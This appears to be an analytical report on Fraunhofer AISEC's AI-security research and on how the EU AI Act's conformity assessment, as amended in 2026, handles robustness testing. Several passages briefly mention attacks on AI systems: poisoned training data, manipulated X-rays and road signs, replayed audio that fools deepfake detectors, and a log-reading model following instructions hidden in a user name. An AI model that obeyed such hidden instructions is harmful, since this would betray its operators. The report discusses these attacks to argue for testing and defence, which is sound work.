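AISEC's two medical projects protect patients' data. TRUSTED, a three-year EU project with about four million euros of funding, is building a prototype data space for personal medical data. The project is meant to provide a service for federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data. The hospital sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which combines them with those from other hospitals. The X-ray reader could then learn from ten hospitals without any image leaving the hospital that took it.

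In ANONY-MED, AISEC works with the Charité hospital in Berlin and the company Smart Reporting on anonymising medical data for AI research. One method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The aim is to give researchers useful statistics without letting them draw conclusions about individual patients.

The working group counts privacy as part of trustworthy AI, so this work contributes to it. But protecting the training data does not test whether the diagnoses are correct. A model trained on perfectly protected X-rays can still miss tumours. Better privacy can also make some checks harder. In federated learning no one sees all the images, so an auditor has more trouble finding out whether they include enough older patients, or whether one hospital's data contain poisoned examples.

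### Eckert on systems out of reach

When Akademie Aktuell asked Eckert in an interview about dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, she suggested stricter approval for systems that nobody can physically reach later. She said developers should consider from the start whether their work could have military relevance, because it might then need a different design. Her examples were satellites and drones, which may need a more robust power supply so that they do not fail in use.

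The suggestion is sensible, since engineers need to find faults beforehand if they cannot repair them afterwards. It does not apply directly to trucks, which return to a depot, or to hospital software. Even for satellites, the case is somewhat weaker because engineers can update the software from the ground, although an attacker may try to use the same connection.

### AISEC's interest in testing

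AISEC sells some of the services that wider testing would require. In slides for a talk, Müller (2023) listed the detection of privacy leaks in AI systems among AISEC's services, along with the checks of models and data. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, AISEC's parent organisation, has an annual research budget of more than 2.5 billion euros, of which over 2.1 billion comes from contract research. About 70 per cent of that contract revenue comes from industry and publicly financed research projects. These figures cover all Fraunhofer institutes, and the proportions may differ at AISEC.

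This interest is no reason to distrust the measurements. AISEC has published the DeePen program, and the replay recordings are available for non-commercial use, so other researchers can repeat much of the work, though they would need to know the vendors to repeat the tests of the commercial detectors. The results also do little to promote the hardening that AISEC offers to customers, since retraining solved only part of the problem in both papers.

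AISEC's financial interest matters more in questions of policy. Its researchers know from experience how easily a detector fails, but the institute could also expect some of the money that the working group wants for research on test methods. The government should also ask people who do not sell tests how many products should need one and who should pay for it.

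## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment and Eckert's proposals for meeting it

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk AI system, meaning one in a category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. The maker pays for the assessment. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed several of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

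### How a high-risk system gets to market

The maker first works out whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6, one way an AI system qualifies is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. The amendments narrowed the term "safety component", as shown in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the new articles. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that detects a person standing in a lift's door would be a safety component, but one that plans the lift's stops to save electricity probably would not.

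A system can also be classed as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A maker can argue that such a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. The maker must then record its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database.

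The maker of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users and human oversight. Article 15, the closest to Eckert's field, also requires the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires the maker to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

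Article 43 then determines who carries out the assessment. For most Annex III uses, the maker alone checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The only Annex III systems that may need a notified body are biometric ones, such as face recognition. Even their makers can do without one if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised. A system that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. For products under Annex I, the maker follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

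### The new deadlines

The law firm Cobalt gives the old and new dates for high-risk systems. The German text of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), gives the new date for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for developing and testing AI systems.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
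| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay for high-risk systems by pointing to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. This lends some support to the call for new criteria and test methods made a year earlier in the June 2025 paper. But the delay does not prove that the methods are missing, because a standard can also be late when a committee cannot agree on its wording.

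The rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the maker can keep selling copies of the system without an assessment under the Act, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption gives makers a reason to release a product early and then leave it unchanged, which is bad for security because a maker who learns of a new attack may need to retrain the model. It is debatable whether such retraining would be a significant change of design.

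### An X-ray reader and a car

Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I. Since the X-ray reader would normally need a notified body under medical device law, it is a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 43, the medical device assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the maker goes through only one procedure. The notified body can examine the training data and run its own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. It could therefore test the program on altered X-rays, though the Act does not require this.

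Existing notified bodies for medical devices may do this work if the authorities have checked their independence and their competence in AI. They have 18 months from 27 July 2026 to apply for designation under the AI Act, so the application period ends about half a year before the Act's rules for medical devices take effect.

The European Commission could still reduce the maker's duties. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's matching requirements, including those of Article 15, as long as overall protection does not fall.

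Cars are in Section B, and the amended Article 2 exempts Section B products from nearly all of this. A program that brakes for pedestrians can count as high-risk under Article 6, but Articles 15 and 43 do not apply to it. A public authority approves each type of car under vehicle law instead. The European Parliament and Council expect the Section B laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but give no date for cars. A new Article 60a lets countries permit tests of such systems in real conditions, under a binding plan agreed with the authorities, to see whether they would meet those requirements. Driverless trucks, such as those in ATLAS-L4, are treated the same way as cars.

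So the maker of the X-ray reader will have to address manipulated images by August 2028, while a carmaker's duty to deal with stickers on road signs depends on vehicle law. The checks on cars may be no weaker, since an authority has to approve every vehicle type and vehicle law has its own cybersecurity rules. But anyone who wants adversarial tests for driving software has to get them written into vehicle law. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply from 2 August 2028.

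### What the June 2025 paper offers

The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat discusses the AI Act in only a few sentences and claims only that some of its recommendations could help implement the Act. Eckert herself does not appear to have commented publicly on conformity assessment under the Act or on the 2026 amendments.

The group's first recommendation is that developers consider the Act's requirements from the start and build in robustness, fairness and privacy in a way they can prove. This is good advice, because a maker who discovers at the assessment stage that the training data were unsuitable may have to retrain the model. But fairness and privacy can conflict, since a maker may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a hiring program treats ethnic groups differently. The amended Act allows this only as an exception, when synthetic, anonymised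 or other data would not be enough, and the maker must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

The group also argues that quick guidance and reference implementations (working examples that others can copy) would give smaller firms legal certainty. The EU is similarly letting smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and requiring the Commission to publish guidance for makers of Annex I products by 1 August 2027. A reference implementation would save a small firm a lot of work, but it would not carry the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so it would offer practical certainty at best until a standard adopted the same solution.

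In proposing automated compliance checks, the group names the EU's data protection regulation, its cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. It does not mention the AI Act there. The checks could fairly easily be extended to the AI Act's paperwork, for example to confirm that the technical documentation is complete and matches the version on sale. Checking compliance with Article 15 would be harder, for the same reason that EMERALD can check encryption settings more easily than robustness.

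The group considers many bureaucratic processes very sensible but says they often cause a great deal of manual work, which generative AI could reduce. It would apparently rather automate these processes than abolish them. Eckert did complain about regulatory hurdles in her 2026 interview with Akademie Aktuell, but she was discussing Germany's innovation system, so the complaint is not evidence that she has turned against the Act.

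A bigger difficulty is that the paper is about generative AI in cybersecurity, much of which is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The maker of the language model that reads log files would therefore probably not need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, even if the model missed many break-ins. The Cyber Resilience Act may still apply to the product.

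Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing for "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A company that wants to know whether its log-reading tool follows instructions hidden in a user name would still have to test the finished product.

### Sandboxes and Germany's implementing law

The group suggests that its test methods and trusted platforms could support the sandboxes that Article 57 requires. It gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for having them ready. That was correct in June 2025, but the amendments have since postponed the deadline by a year.

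In a sandbox, a maker and the authority agree on a plan for developing, training and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The plan can include tests in real conditions. Notified bodies must take the authority's final report into account favourably, which is meant to speed up the conformity assessment. Sandboxes suit the group's proposal quite well because researchers could use them to try an adversarial test on several real products, measure how long it takes and how often it gives false alarms, and bring the results to the standards committees.

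The group defines trusted platforms as secure environments on ordinary cloud services where organisations can adapt and run models under their own control. It recommends starting with a pilot for public administration, with the BSI and the data protection authorities involved. It estimates that a first version using public data could be ready within a few weeks. A small firm could benefit from using such a platform in a sandbox because it would not have to build the secure environment itself. The firm would still need the tests, however, because a secure platform does not make the model on it robust.

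When the group wrote, the government planned to give the sandbox task to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. The Bundestag passed the law implementing the AI Act on 12 June 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority and the coordinating body, according to eco (2026), the internet industry association. The law also creates a joint federal and state committee on AI and provides for a later evaluation of enforcement.

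eco welcomes that Germany adopts the EU requirements one to one, but criticises the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur for having no power to give other authorities instructions. It fears that authorities will apply the Act differently and that start-ups and smaller firms will suffer most. The association speaks for companies that the law regulates, but the worry is reasonable. If two authorities disagree about how much adversarial testing is "appropriate", the centre can advise them but cannot settle the matter.

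Some generative AI will be outside German supervision. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for supervising the company as the system's provider, with exceptions that include AI in Annex I products.

### Where the law and the proposal fit badly

Suppose the X-ray reader misses 1 per cent of tumours on ordinary images and 30 per cent on images that an attacker has altered. Article 15 does not specify whether this is an appropriate level of robustness. The maker sets the threshold, and a notified body decides whether to accept it. The group's criteria catalogues could supply numbers, but meeting them would give the system a legal presumption of conformity only if they became harmonised standards or the Commission adopted them as common specifications.

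Certification has a more direct legal route under Article 42. A certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. A scheme with adversarial tests for AI would therefore give the group's proposal legal force. The amendments also confirm a similar route for products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, but only as far as the declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. The X-ray reader cannot use this second route because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices.

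Self-assessment is a bigger obstacle. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use for which countries can designate notified bodies. The Act does not require the maker of a program that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness to get an outside certificate, though the maker could buy one voluntarily and large customers might insist on it.

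Certifiers also need access, because the group wants tests to cover the whole "AI ecosystem", and the maker of a hiring program may have bought its language model from another company. The amended Article 25 helps by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The amendments also add fines for breaches. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose models.

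Retraining may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. The law defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not need a new assessment, even if the system keeps learning in use.

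Continuous certification could work within this rule. In the first assessment, the maker of the X-ray reader could describe monthly retraining on new images from the same types of machine, and commit to withdrawing any version that misses more than a stated share of tumours in a fixed set of ordinary and manipulated images. The June version could then replace the March version without a new assessment under the AI Act, although medical device law has its own rules on changes. If the maker wanted the program to read CT scans as well, it would need a new assessment even if the monthly results were good.

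The plan has to be specific, though. "We will retrain the model regularly" would allow almost anything, while an overly strict plan might stop the maker from responding to an unforeseen attack. New attacks are also the main reason for renewing security evidence. A sensible plan would let the maker add attacks to the test series at any time but require outside approval to remove one or relax a threshold. Notified bodies' certificates under the Act can run for up to five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III uses, so without such updates a certificate could stay valid for years based on tests against old attacks.

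### Lighter rules or independent checks

There is a good case for keeping the rules light. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and the trial with the art installation RIOT showed that assessing even a small network can take a long time. If every hiring program had to be assessed by a notified body, the few qualified assessors would probably have long queues, and large companies could bear the delay more easily than start-ups. The maker also knows its system best. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly on the grounds that certifiers' experience is in product safety. It describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable at least for an initial phase.

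However, the people these systems harm are often not the customers. A hospital can refuse to buy an X-ray reader without a good certificate, but a job applicant has no say in which program the employer uses. Market pressure protects applicants only if employers care about the same faults. Authorities can investigate and fine the maker later, but by then the program may have rejected thousands of people.

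A maker that assesses its own system also chooses which attacks to test it against. It could in good faith omit a simple attack, such as replaying a recording through a loudspeaker, which made even the best detector in AISEC's experiment much less reliable.

Independence probably matters most in adversarial testing, where the maker has the least reason to look hard for failures. An outside body that only reads the maker's documents would add cost and find few failures. One compromise would be to leave the paperwork to the maker and require an outside attack test for the Annex III systems that can do the most damage. That would require a change to Article 43. The Commission can already extend assessment by notified bodies to more Annex III uses, but when it does, it must consider whether enough of these bodies have the capacity for the work.
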